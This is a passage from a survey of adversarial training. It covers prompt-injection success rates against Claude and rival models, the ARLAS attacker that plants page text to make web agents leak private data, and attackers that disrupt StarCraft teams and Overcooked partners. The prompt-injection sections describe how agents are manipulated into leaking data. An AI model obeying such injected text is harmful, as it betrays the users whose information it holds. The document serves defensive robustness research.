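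By then, no attack in Anthropic's original test succeeded against its newest models, so the company switched to stronger attacks from professional testers. Without safeguards, these succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. The best safeguards of November 2025 had looked very effective in the earlier test, but in the new one they only lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 from 17.6% to 16.7%. Some of that difference may come from changes in the models' settings and the grading. With the newest safeguards, including a classifier that checks each action before Claude takes it, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against another model, Fable 5. Anthropic does not say how many attempts the new test allowed.

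### The number of attempts

A low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time in a test by Gray Swan, a security company. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, because attempts are not independent, and some tasks may resist almost every attack.

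An attack's chance of success also depends on the kind of task. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which describes the model's safety tests, gives results for 40 coding scenarios with 200 attack attempts at each. With reasoning on and no safeguards, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 scenarios. Safeguards reduced this to four scenarios. The previous model, Opus 4.8, failed in 23 scenarios without safeguards and 15 with them.

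Anthropic calls this attacker adaptive, but it was trained against earlier models and not retrained against Opus 5. Gemini 2.5 also looked much safer when tested with attacks developed against its predecessor. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but this covers only the attacks Anthropic tried.

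### Attacks written by outsiders

The closest thing to an independent test is a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several developers. Participants attacked leading models in 28 scenarios, and the benchmark uses 1,130 attacks that worked across several models. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds, from the Opus 5 system card.

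| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | not given | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not given | 43.9% |

The comparison is stronger evidence than a developer's private test because outsiders wrote the attacks. However, Anthropic reported the results itself, and the attacks did not adapt to each model. Anthropic also trains Claude on attacks from outside testers, so some of Claude's advantage may come from training on similar ones. Anthropic tested Claude without additional safeguards, while some rivals may have had theirs switched on.

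The benchmark ranks the three GPT-5.6 models in the opposite order to OpenAI's indirect tests, which found Luna the most robust and Sol the least. The choice of attacks can therefore change the ranking even among one developer's models, so success rates from different developers' tests are not directly comparable.

### A smaller experiment with control groups

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), at Google and the University of Texas at Austin, tested the effect of co-training more directly in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*. Their system, ARLAS, trains an attacker together with an assistant that performs short tasks on simulated websites. The assistant holds fictional private information, and the attacker adds text to the page before each action.

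If the assistant leaks any of the information, the attacker earns 1 point and the assistant loses 1. If the assistant completes the task, it earns 1 and the attacker loses 1. If it fails without leaking anything, both lose 1. This last outcome means the game is not zero-sum, although Wang and colleagues call it that. As in AdvGame, the attacker gains nothing by merely confusing its opponent. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) instead gives the attacker the negative of the defender's average reward. That reward combines safety and usefulness, so the attacker can also gain by disrupting the task.

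ARLAS reduces the risk of cycling by training the assistant against randomly chosen versions of the attacker from every earlier stage. The attacker always trains against the newest assistant, so it has to find weaknesses that remain. *CoER* (2026), a defence against adaptive prompt injection, also uses a population of past opponents.

Wang and colleagues first trained both models to imitate successful runs by larger models, because untrained models rarely succeeded. They then compared several ways to train Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. The first two columns show results against ARLAS's final attacker. AgentDojo is a separate benchmark with unfamiliar tasks and attacks.

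| Training | Information leaked | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55% | 15% | 38% | 6.3% |
| Tasks only, no attacker | 48% | 26% | 59% | 8.0% |
| Attacker revises attacks but its network is fixed | 39% | 34% | 57% | 6.5% |
| Co-training with the newest attacker only | 41% | 33% | 55% | 6.6% |
| ARLAS | 34% | 35% | 56% | 5.4% |

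ARLAS reduced leaks by 21 percentage points, and training against an attacker with a fixed network reduced them by 16. The five-point difference is a rough estimate of what ARLAS gained by letting the attacker learn. It may be too high, because the test used the attacker that ARLAS had trained with. Averaged over four attackers, the leak rate was 12% for ARLAS and 15% for the model trained against the fixed attacker.

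Without an attack, ARLAS appears to improve task performance from the original model's 38% to 56%. A control trained on tasks alone reached 59%, so defending against attacks probably lowered performance by about three percentage points. On AgentDojo, ARLAS lowered the original model's attack success rate by less than one percentage point.

With a different model, Qwen3 14B, the attacker improved more than the assistant did. ARLAS's final attacker obtained private information from the trained assistant in 17% of attempts, compared with 12% for the original model. The trained assistant's leak rate against each of the four earlier attackers was about one percentage point lower than the original's.

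## StarCraft teams trained with disrupted members and messages

A cooperating team can fail even if an attacker controls only one member, because the others have learned to rely on that member and may carry on with a plan that no longer works. Researchers often study this problem in small battles from StarCraft II. They train a team of units together with an adversary that overrides some of the units' actions or hides what they see. In related work, the adversary can alter the messages between team members.

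### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, is a collection of battles between a trained team and an enemy squad that follows scripted rules. Each trained unit has its own policy and sees only what is within a fixed distance. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the game's rules in detail. A unit's observation includes its own condition and the position, distance, health and type of each enemy and teammate in range. At each step, a unit can move in one of four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy. Medical units can heal teammates.

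The whole team shares one reward, with points for the damage it does, 10 more for each enemy it kills and 200 for winning. The battle ends when one side has no units left or time runs out. Researchers usually report the share of battles the team wins.

| Map | Team | Enemy | Actions per unit | Numbers in each observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 marines | Same | 9 | 30 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 3 stalkers | 3 zealots | 9 | 36 |
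| 2s3z | 2 stalkers, 3 zealots | Same | 11 | 80 |
| 8m | 8 marines | Same | 14 | 80 |
| 1c3s5z | 1 colossus, 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | Same | 15 | 162 |
| MMM | 1 medivac, 2 marauders, 7 marines | Same | 16 | 160 |

Researchers model these battles as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which has eight parts:

$$\langle \mathcal{N}, S, A, P, \Omega, O, R, \gamma \rangle$$

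Here 𝒩 is the set of agents, *S* is the set of possible states, and *A* contains every combination of the agents' actions. *P* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agents' actions. Ω is the set of possible observations, and *O* determines which one each agent receives. *R* is the shared reward, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. Each agent chooses its actions using only its own history of observations and actions, and the team tries to maximise its expected total reward.

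The number of joint actions grows very quickly with team size. Three marines with nine actions each have 729 combinations, while eight marines with 14 actions each have about 1.5 billion. Most methods tested on SMAC therefore use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm can use the full state of the battle to estimate how good a joint action is. After training, each unit chooses its actions using only its own history.

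QMIX, the usual starting point in these experiments, gives each unit *i* a network that estimates a value *Q*ⁱ for each of its actions. Another network combines the values of the chosen actions into a team value, *Q*ᵗᵒᵗ, which never falls when one unit's value rises. The units can therefore maximize the team value by each picking their own highest-valued action, without comparing 1.5 billion combinations.

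### How one member can lose a battle

Suppose a team of three units fights three enemy units, every unit has 6 health, and every shot removes 1. Each enemy fires at a different unit, while the team fires together at one enemy at a time. The team kills an enemy every two steps and wins after six steps with two units alive.

Now suppose an attacker stops one unit from firing. The other two need three steps for each kill. After six steps they have killed two enemies, but the team has lost two units, and its survivor has 3 health left against an enemy with 6. The team loses, even though the other two units play exactly as before. They might still win with a different plan, such as retreating until fewer enemies can fire at once, but ordinary training gives them little reason to learn one.

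### Evolved attackers with a limited budget

A team can prepare for such failures by training against an attacker but, as with robots, a team that trains against only one attacker may learn to beat only that one. To address this, *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ROMANCE, a method that trains teams against a varied population of attackers.

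An attacker in ROMANCE has a budget of *K* attacks per battle. A counter starts at *K* and drops by one each time the attacker replaces the action a unit has chosen. When the counter reaches zero, the attacker can do nothing more. It forces its victim to take the action with the lowest individual value, so its remaining problem is when to attack. An evolutionary procedure generates attackers that minimise

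$$L_{\text{adv}}(\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L_{\text{opt}}(\phi_j) \;-\; \alpha\, L_{\text{div}}(\phi)$$

Here φⱼ are the parameters of attacker *j*, out of *n*. The first term falls as the attackers reduce the team's reward. The second, weighted by α, rewards the attackers for behaving differently from one another. Without it, all *n* attackers could converge on the same tactic.

If an attacker never changes, the team can treat it as part of the environment. Yuan and colleagues prove that the game then reduces to another Dec-POMDP, which standard training methods can solve. The proof does not cover a team and attackers that keep adapting to each other, so it does not rule out cycles like the one in matching pennies.

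*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested ROMANCE on all six maps against evolved attackers not seen in training. ROMANCE won 87.5% of battles on average, compared with 69.6% for ordinary QMIX and 77.9% for a team trained with RARL, the method with a single learned adversary from the robot experiments. RAP, which trains against a population without evolving it, won 81.5%. These results support training against varied attackers, although RARL's results varied so much between runs that the difference between RARL and RAP is uncertain. Without an attack, ROMANCE won 97.0% of battles, only slightly fewer than QMIX's 98.7%.

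### Loyalty as a hidden type

A limit of *K* attacks suits brief interference, but a broken robot or a captured unit may misbehave for the whole task. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) models such lasting failures. Engineers call a component Byzantine if it can fail in any way, including by misleading other components. In the game, chance makes each team member loyal or faulty, and its teammates do not learn which. The budget is the number of faulty members, each of which can do as much damage as its available actions allow.

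A game in which players do not know one another's types is called a Bayesian game. Loyal members form beliefs about their teammates from what they observe, and act on those beliefs. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a particular teammate is faulty. A loyal teammate fires at the agreed target 95% of the time and a faulty one 20% of the time. If this teammate fails to fire at the target, Bayes' rule gives a new probability that it is faulty:

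$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.64$$

After a second failure, the probability rises to about 97%, and the others should stop counting on this teammate's fire.

Preparing for the worst at every moment can make a team's policies too cautious. Members that hold beliefs about whether their teammates are faulty can instead cooperate fully until they have evidence of a fault. This approach is weakest against an adversary that behaves loyally until the decisive moment, because its earlier actions give no evidence against it.

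### Attacking the units that come to help

When one unit is in trouble, its teammates can protect it, and a team that trains against attacks on single units learns to do this. The Wolfpack attack also disables the helpers. It begins by forcing a randomly chosen unit to take the action that lowers the team value most. Over the following steps, it does the same to the teammates that seem most likely to respond. If a battle contains up to *K*_WP such attacks, each with *t*_WP follow-up steps, the budget is

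$$K = K_{\text{WP}} \times (t_{\text{WP}} + 1)$$

The experiments used three follow-up steps and allowed one Wolfpack attack per battle on 8m, so *K* was 4. With three helpers under attack at each follow-up step, the attacker could replace ten actions. An attacker that targets one unit at a time could replace at most four with the same *K*, so part of the Wolfpack attack's strength comes from replacing more actions.

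The attacker predicts which teammates will help by calculating how a single training update in response to the first strike would change each one's action values. It then picks those with the largest changes. This measure is indirect, because the units do not learn during a battle, but it produced more damaging attacks than picking the nearest units.

A separate network, trained on past battles, predicts how much an attack at each of the next 20 steps would lower the team value. The attacker favours the steps with the largest predicted drops but chooses partly at random. For three steps with predicted drops of 3, 2 and 1, its default setting would give the first a weight of about 87% and the last less than 2%. With much less randomness, the attacks came only at particular steps and the resulting teams were less robust.

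WALL is QMIX trained against this attack. ERNIE penalises a policy if small changes to its input greatly alter its actions, and "random attacks" means training in which units sometimes take random actions. The table gives win rates averaged over the six maps.

| Training | No attack | Random attacks | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
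| Random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| RARL | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| RAP | 94.7% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| ERNIE | 99.1% | 82.7% | 76.0% | 50.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

The team trained on random attacks is the most useful control because those attacks did not target its weaknesses. Against the Wolfpack attack, random training raised the win rate by 24.1 points and WALL raised it by 54.0, so a little under half of WALL's improvement did not require a targeted attacker. Random training also did slightly better than ROMANCE in this test. ROMANCE's clear advantage over random training, 10.6 points, was against the kind of attacker ROMANCE had trained with.

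WALL also beat ROMANCE against ROMANCE's own attackers, which suggests that practice with several failures at once prepares a team for single failures too. In one recorded battle, the unaffected units moved to cover the ones under attack. But Lee and colleagues searched for the best settings for the Wolfpack attack and used the original developers' recommended settings for the other methods, which favours WALL in the comparison.

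The results behind these averages also differ widely between maps. On 3s_vs_3z, ROMANCE won 98.6% of battles under the Wolfpack attack, which left almost no room for improvement. On 8m, ROMANCE won 28.6% and WALL won 83.6%.

### Cutting the links between units

The Wolfpack attacker and ROMANCE's attackers rely on QMIX's learned action values. Those values can be unreliable for poor actions, and attacks based on them sometimes just made units move back and forth. IBAL, the interaction-breaking method that Lee, Kang and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead trains a team against an attacker that tries to make one group of units independent of the rest.

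IBAL measures dependence with mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. If two marines always fire at the same one of two equally likely targets, knowing one marine's choice reveals the other's, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If they choose independently, it is zero. At the start of each battle, IBAL randomly divides the team into groups *G*₁ and *G*₂. It then splits the influence of *G*₂ on *G*₁ into two parts:

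$$I\big(o^{G_1}_{t+1}, a^{G_1}_t;\, a^{G_2}_t \mid \tau_t\big) = I\big(o^{G_1}_{t+1};\, a^{G_2}_t \mid a^{G_1}_t, \tau_t\big) + I\big(a^{G_1}_t;\, a^{G_2}_t \mid \tau_t\big)$$

Here *o* stands for observations, *a* for actions and τ for the history so far. The first part on the right measures how much the actions of *G*₂ affect what *G*₁ sees next. The second measures how closely the two groups' actions are connected.

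The attacker reduces the first part by setting to zero the numbers in each unit's observation that depend most on the other group. On 3m, a marine separated from the other two loses 10 of its 30 numbers. In a StarCraft test, the chosen numbers were those describing teammates, so a designer could probably have picked them by hand. The attacker reduces the second part by replacing the actions of units in *G*₁ with whichever available actions are least connected to those of *G*₂. In the recorded battles, this usually meant retreating, and a medivac stopped healing. The game is non-zero-sum because the attacker minimises dependence rather than the team's reward.

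The attacker's budget has three limits. The first is *K*, the maximum number of units in *G*₁, which is one on the three smallest maps and four on the others. The second is how many numbers the attacker can hide. The third is the probability that the attacker replaces actions at each step, which starts at 1/*K* and can rise when the team wins at least 80% of its battles. If *K* is 1, that probability starts at 100%, so the attacker controls the separated unit for the whole battle.

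These are the win rates on 3m. ATLA is the method from the robot experiments that trains against false observations.

| Training | No attack | Random noise and actions | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack attack | Interaction-breaking attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 96.0% | 45.0% | 62.5% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| ATLA | 97.2% | 58.0% | 45.8% | 45.6% | 0.0% |
| ROMANCE | 97.1% | 49.7% | 88.5% | 41.0% | 1.0% |
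| WALL | 97.2% | 48.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 0.0% |
| IBAL | 98.6% | 62.3% | 89.0% | 70.1% | 78.3% |

Taking away control of one of three marines and hiding it from the other two defeated almost every team, but IBAL still won 78.3% of games. On the 3s_vs_3z and 2s3z maps, IBAL won 91.7% and 78.7% under the same attack, while the best of the other methods won 39.2% and 13.5%.

Lee and colleagues conclude in the IBAL paper that broken interaction is a critical cause of failed cooperation. Their test does not separate the type of attack from its size, because the IBAL attacker controls a unit throughout the battle while the Wolfpack attacker has only a few steps. A fairer comparison would give the same continuous control to an attacker that minimises the team value.

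Neither IBAL nor WALL trained against four of the test conditions: no attack, random disturbances, evolved attackers and a gradient-based attack on observations. Averaged over these four, IBAL's win rate on 3m is 84.3% and WALL's is 75.6%. IBAL also leads by 1.9 points on 2s3z and 0.7 points on 3s_vs_3z. Against the Wolfpack attack, WALL does better on 3m and 2s3z.

A more natural test removes a random unit from the team before the battle. On 8m, IBAL's seven remaining marines still beat eight enemies 88.4% of the time. IBAL fills the hidden parts of observations with zeros during training. A version trained with random noise instead won 78.1%, and one trained with deliberately misleading values won only 38.5%. SMAC also uses zeros for teammates that are dead or out of sight, so training with zeros probably gives the most relevant practice for a missing teammate. Healthier marines also learned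 to move forward and take the place of one in danger, and injured units learned to follow the medivac when it retreated so they could be healed.

### Tampered messages

Some teams coordinate by sending explicit messages, which an attacker can falsify without tampering with any unit's own observations or actions. In the two-door example, an adversary that could reverse every message made the messages worthless. A defence therefore needs other information to check the messages against.

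In *Mis-spoke or Mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) train an attacker to produce the most damaging messages and a defence to reconstruct the originals. Their method, R-MACRL, treats the two as opponents in a zero-sum game to improve the defence's worst case. They report that message attacks damaged many existing methods for communicating teams and that R-MACRL made those methods more robust.

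Reconstruction works when the team has overlapping information. If two units report an enemy to the north and a third reports it to the south, the receiver can suspect the third message and replace it with the likelier location. But if only the third unit can see the enemy, its report may be true and the most valuable one the team has. The receiver can't always distinguish a surprising but true report from a false one, so a defence that rejects unusual messages may discard the information that made communication worthwhile.

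### Whether robustness carries over to other disturbances

Most of the StarCraft experiments change the training method and keep the rest of the setup fixed. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how much robustness depends on the kind of disturbance and on ordinary training choices. Its 18 tasks involve robot hands, groups of quadrotors, traffic, and voltage control in power grids.

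They report 82,620 experiments, which took about 230,000 hours on graphics processors. They trained 3,060 teams, using 34 training configurations on 18 tasks with five random starting points each, and tested every team 27 times, once under normal conditions and twice under each of 13 disturbances. Six disturbances alter observations, six alter actions, and one changes conditions such as the density of obstacles. The attacks on observations and actions are random, greedy or learned, and affect either all agents slightly or one agent more strongly.

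Teams that did better under normal conditions also coped better with mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more damaging. Resistance to altered actions was also a poor predictor of resistance to false observations or changed conditions, and results differed between attacks on one agent and attacks on all of them. Li and colleagues' statistical test shows only that correlations were lower across these categories than within them, so some connection may remain, although they call these forms of robustness uncorrelated.

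These teams had trained without attacks, so the study tests whether a team that happens to resist one disturbance also resists another. The IBAL experiments test more directly whether adversarial training against one disturbance helps against another. One team trained against a gradient-based attack on observations, in the style of Goodfellow and colleagues, while WALL trained against altered actions. Each cell gives the win rates on 3m, 3s_vs_3z and 2s3z, in that order.

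| Training | Attack on observations | Evolved attack on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 76.3% / 67.8% / 58.3% | 62.5% / 71.9% / 53.8% |
| Against the observation attack | 96.3% / 98.8% / 95.7% | 45.8% / 68.8% / 62.5% |
| WALL | 70.0% / 90.7% / 86.7% | 86.7% / 96.2% / 87.5% |

Training on false observations almost eliminated losses to that attack, but gave no consistent protection against altered actions. WALL's training on altered actions helped against false observations on two maps and may have hurt slightly on the third. A unit whose teammates misbehave reaches unusual positions, which might give WALL's teams broader practice than small changes to a few numbers in their observations. Li and colleagues, several of whom developed the Byzantine method, report that policies it had trained to withstand altered actions also remained vulnerable to false observations.

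### Withstanding a disturbance and recovering from it

Li and colleagues also distinguish robustness from resilience. Robustness is how well a team does while a disturbance continues. Resilience is how well it does afterwards, starting from the situation that the disturbance has left behind. For a team policy π,

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big] \qquad J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge t_u}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

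*u* is the disturbance and *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*. In the first formula, the team starts from a normal state *s*₀ and the disturbance acts throughout. In the second, the team starts at time *t*ᵤ from the disturbed state *s*ᵤ and faces no further disturbance.

Two tests with quadrotors show why both robustness and resilience need to be measured. In the first, false observations kept the quadrotors from holding their positions near their goals, but they reached the goals once the observations were accurate again, so the team was resilient but not robust. In the second, the quadrotors reached their shared goal despite additional and larger obstacles, with minor collisions. They then started again from where this disturbance had left them, close to the goal. One accelerated too quickly and overshot, and neither settled there properly. They had little practice at starting so close during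 training.

The StarCraft win rates combine a team's ability to withstand an attack with its ability to recover afterward. A Wolfpack attack lasts only a few steps, so a team can win through either ability. When IBAL's attacker controls a unit for the whole battle, the team has no time left to recover.

### How much ordinary tuning achieves

Before training starts, developers choose settings such as the size of each network and how fast it learns. In 9 of the 18 tasks, these settings affected the results more than the choice between three popular algorithms did. Li and colleagues found that results generally improved when the critic network, which estimates future reward, learned faster than the actor network, which chooses actions. Replacing a common activation function with one that still passes on a small signal when its input is negative also helped.

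Another useful change was to keep the best saved version of a team instead of the last. Li and colleagues chose the version with the highest combined score for normal performance, robustness and resilience. The last version is one of the candidates, so the chosen version cannot have a lower combined score than it in the same tests.

With the best settings for each task, normal performance improved by 52.6% on average, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3%, without any training against an attacker. The researchers chose the settings using the same measures they reported, so new tests would probably show smaller gains. As a stronger check, they applied these settings, selected for ordinary teams, to ERNIE. Its normal performance improved by 89.4%, its robustness by 65.8% and its resilience by 83.0%. The reported averages don't compare tuned ERNIE with a tuned ordinary team, so they don't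 show how much ERNIE's special training adds when both have good settings.

Some of this advice does not apply to StarCraft, because having all agents share one network helped in SMAC, although it usually reduced performance in the main tasks. The broader warning does apply, because a new method can appear better if its developers tune it more carefully than the methods they compare it with. The StarCraft comparisons would be more convincing if every method had been tuned equally.

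MADDPG, which adds random noise to its agents' actions throughout training, withstood altered actions better than the other two algorithms. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the noise. As in the Wolfpack experiments, random disruptions during training gave a team some protection even though they weren't designed to exploit it.

### Failures without an attacker

Teams can also fail when nobody interferes with them. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) look for starting positions from which a trained team miscoordinates. Running every possible battle would take too long, so their method, DisQ, uses the agents' value estimates to decide which ones to run.

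Agents that share a reward should estimate roughly the same total reward from the same situation. If one agent's best action has an estimated value of 100 and another's has 20, at least one agent is probably mispredicting what the team will do. DisQ runs a test only when this gap exceeds a threshold. Checking the gap takes one calculation per agent and no simulated steps, so DisQ can reject an unpromising test with very little computation.

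A test counts as a failure if the team's total reward falls more than a set number of standard deviations below its mean. With a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 15 and a limit of two standard deviations, any total below 70 is a failure. Gross and colleagues tested DisQ in four simpler environments, on teams whose agents shared one network and teams whose agents had separate ones. In most of the configurations they tried, DisQ found more failures than random testing or a genetic algorithm that searches for bad starting positions.

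A low total may result from one agent acting badly rather than from poor coordination. Two agents with different views of a situation can also have good reasons to expect different rewards. DisQ checks only the starting position, so it misses disagreements that develop later. It would need changes to work with QMIX, whose individual values feed into a mixing network and do not have to predict the same total. The agents in these tests had trained together, whereas partners that trained separately may follow incompatible conventions even when all of them are trained to cooperate.

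## Cooking-game agents trained to work with unfamiliar partners

Researchers often use the video game Overcooked to test whether an agent can work with a partner it has never met. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both receive the same reward for each delivery, so this is a common-payoff game. Carroll and colleagues made Overcooked a research benchmark in 2019 with five kitchens, and Liang and colleagues added a sixth in 2024.

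| Kitchen | What makes it hard |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks get in each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Little, since each cook can make soup alone in its own half |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks block each other unless they circulate the same way |
| Forced Coordination | One cook has to pass ingredients to the other |
| Counter Circuit | A longer ring that allows several ways to divide the work |
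| Multi-Strategy Counter | The cooks can make soup from onions or tomatoes |

### Private conventions

In Coordination Ring, agents trained by self-play settle by chance on walking clockwise or counterclockwise, like the robots that learned to keep left or right in a corridor. After training, an agent may never have met a partner walking in the other direction.

The problem is worse in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, because players use conventions to convey information. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they have a limited supply of hints about colour or rank. The team scores up to 25 points by playing cards in order. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) describes how agents develop a private code. If an agent happens to take some unrelated action more often when its partner holds a playable card, the partner learns to play a card after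 seeing that action. Training strengthens the habit because the team scores. Agents from another training run will probably give the same action a different meaning.

According to *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019), Bard and colleagues found that agents that scored between 20 and 22 points with copies of themselves scored at most 5 with agents from other training runs.

### Other-Play and varied partners

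Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, discourages conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. Suppose two players must press the same button without talking. Matching on any of three identical red buttons earns 10 points, and matching on the only blue button earns 9. Self-play can settle on any of the red buttons. Other-Play shuffles the identical buttons for one player during training, so pressing a particular red button succeeds a third of the time and earns 3.3 points on average. The blue button earns 9 points every time, so both players learn to press it, even if they train separately.

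Shuffling helps only when the choices are interchangeable. In Hanabi, rank hints and colour hints are different kinds of move, so an agent can still come to rely on one of them. Cui and colleagues tested an Other-Play agent that prefers rank hints. It scored 24.1 with itself, 4.8 with an agent that prefers colour hints and 9.3 with a network trained to imitate human players.

Population training instead gives the learner many partners. Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) trains several self-play agents from different random starting points and saves early, middle and late versions of each. The learner then trains with all of them, so it meets different conventions and levels of skill. Maximum Entropy Population (MEP) adds a reward for variety among the partners. Both methods fix the partners before the learner starts training, so the partners may not show the kinds of behaviour the learner handles worst.

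### Why a hostile partner is a poor teacher

An adversary could look for those weaknesses, as it does for an image classifier. But a partner that simply minimises the shared score has an easy way to succeed, which is to stop cooperating. Suppose two players score 10 if both choose A, 8 if both choose B and 0 otherwise, and the partner may also quit:

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner quits |
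|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner chooses A** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Learner chooses B** | 0 | 8 | 0 |

If the learner still tries both options, the partner can keep the score at 0 every time only by quitting. The learner then gets 0 whichever option it chooses, so its rewards don't favour either one. Researchers call this quitting self-sabotage because it lowers the partner's own reward too.

Regret gives the adversary a better objective. It is the best score anyone could achieve with a given partner, minus the learner's score with that partner:

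$$\text{Regret}(\pi_P,\pi_C)=\max_{\pi}V(\pi_P,\pi)-V(\pi_P,\pi_C)$$

Here π_P is the partner's policy, π_C is the learner's and *V* is the pair's expected score. Nobody can score with a partner that quits, so the regret is 0 − 0 = 0 and the adversary gains nothing by quitting. If the learner plays B and the partner always plays A, the regret is 10 − 0 = 10, and the learner can remove it by switching to A.

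Sometimes no strategy has zero regret with every partner. If the learner chooses A with probability *p*, its regret is 10(1 − *p*) with a partner fixed on A and 8*p* with one fixed on B. The best compromise is *p* = 5/9, which leaves a regret of about 4.4 in both cases. The learner can do better if the game lasts several rounds, because it can watch the partner and then adapt.

### GOAT

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, combined regret with a restriction on the adversary. In their method, GOAT, the adversary can only choose among partners that a separate network, the generative model, can already imitate.

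The researchers first recorded 100,000 games between MEP agents and trained the generative model on them. This model compresses a player's behaviour into a code of 16 numbers and can turn a code back into a player. Nearby codes give similar players, and codes between two known players give blends of them. The researchers then froze the model and repeated four steps:

1. The adversary takes a random code and changes it into another code.
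2. The frozen model turns the new code into a partner.
3. The partner plays one game with a copy of itself and one with the learner.
4. The adversary updates to widen the gap between the two scores, and the learner updates to raise its own score.

The objective is

$$\min_{\pi_C}\max_{\pi_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[V(\pi_P,\pi_P)-V(\pi_P,\pi_C)\big]$$

where *z* is the random code and π_A is the adversary that changes it. The partner's score with its own copy stands in for the best possible score, which would be expensive to compute.

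This shortcut can miss useful partners. A cook that only fills pots and never delivers soup scores 0 with a copy of itself, but it could do well with a partner that delivers. GOAT would assign this cook a regret of zero or less, so the adversary would have no incentive to choose it, even if the learner worked badly with it.

Freezing the model was not enough by itself. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that the model cannot produce sabotage because it learned only from cooperative games. Yet when they trained the adversary to minimise the score instead of maximising regret, it mostly chose one small group of codes, including one that produced a partner standing still in a corner. The regret-maximising adversary moved between groups of codes during training, and it produced a better learner on Multi-Strategy Counter when they tested both learners with a simulated human.

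In the main test, 40 people recruited online each played one round with each of six agents, in random order. The kitchens were Counter Circuit and Multi-Strategy Counter. The agents were GOAT, FCP, MEP, CoMeDi (a population method described below), an agent trained with an imitation of human players, and GAMMA. GAMMA is the most useful control because it uses the same kind of generative model as GOAT but draws partners from it at random.

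On Multi-Strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% higher than GAMMA, which Chaudhary and colleagues identify as the previous best method. On Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from GAMMA's or MEP's, possibly because all three were close to the best achievable score. The adversarial search seems to have helped only on Multi-Strategy Counter, the kitchen with more possible strategies. The paper gives average scores only in graphs.

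The statistical tests overstate the certainty of the result. On Multi-Strategy Counter, the reported *p*-value for GOAT's advantage over CoMeDi is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is implausibly small for scores from 40 people. The tests may have treated many measurements from the same game as independent. Each person also played only six rounds, enough to try the six agents in one kitchen, so each kitchen may have had about 20 players.

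### Partners that sabotage only strangers

In a longer game, a partner can have high regret and still be a saboteur. Suppose the A-or-B game lasts ten rounds, and the learner opens with B and then copies the partner's previous choice. A tolerant partner that always plays A scores 90 out of a possible 100 with this learner, so its regret is 10. A second partner also plays A but quits for good after the first mismatch. It could score 100 with the right teammate but scores 0 with this learner, so its regret is 100. An adversary that maximises regret would therefore select the partner that quits.

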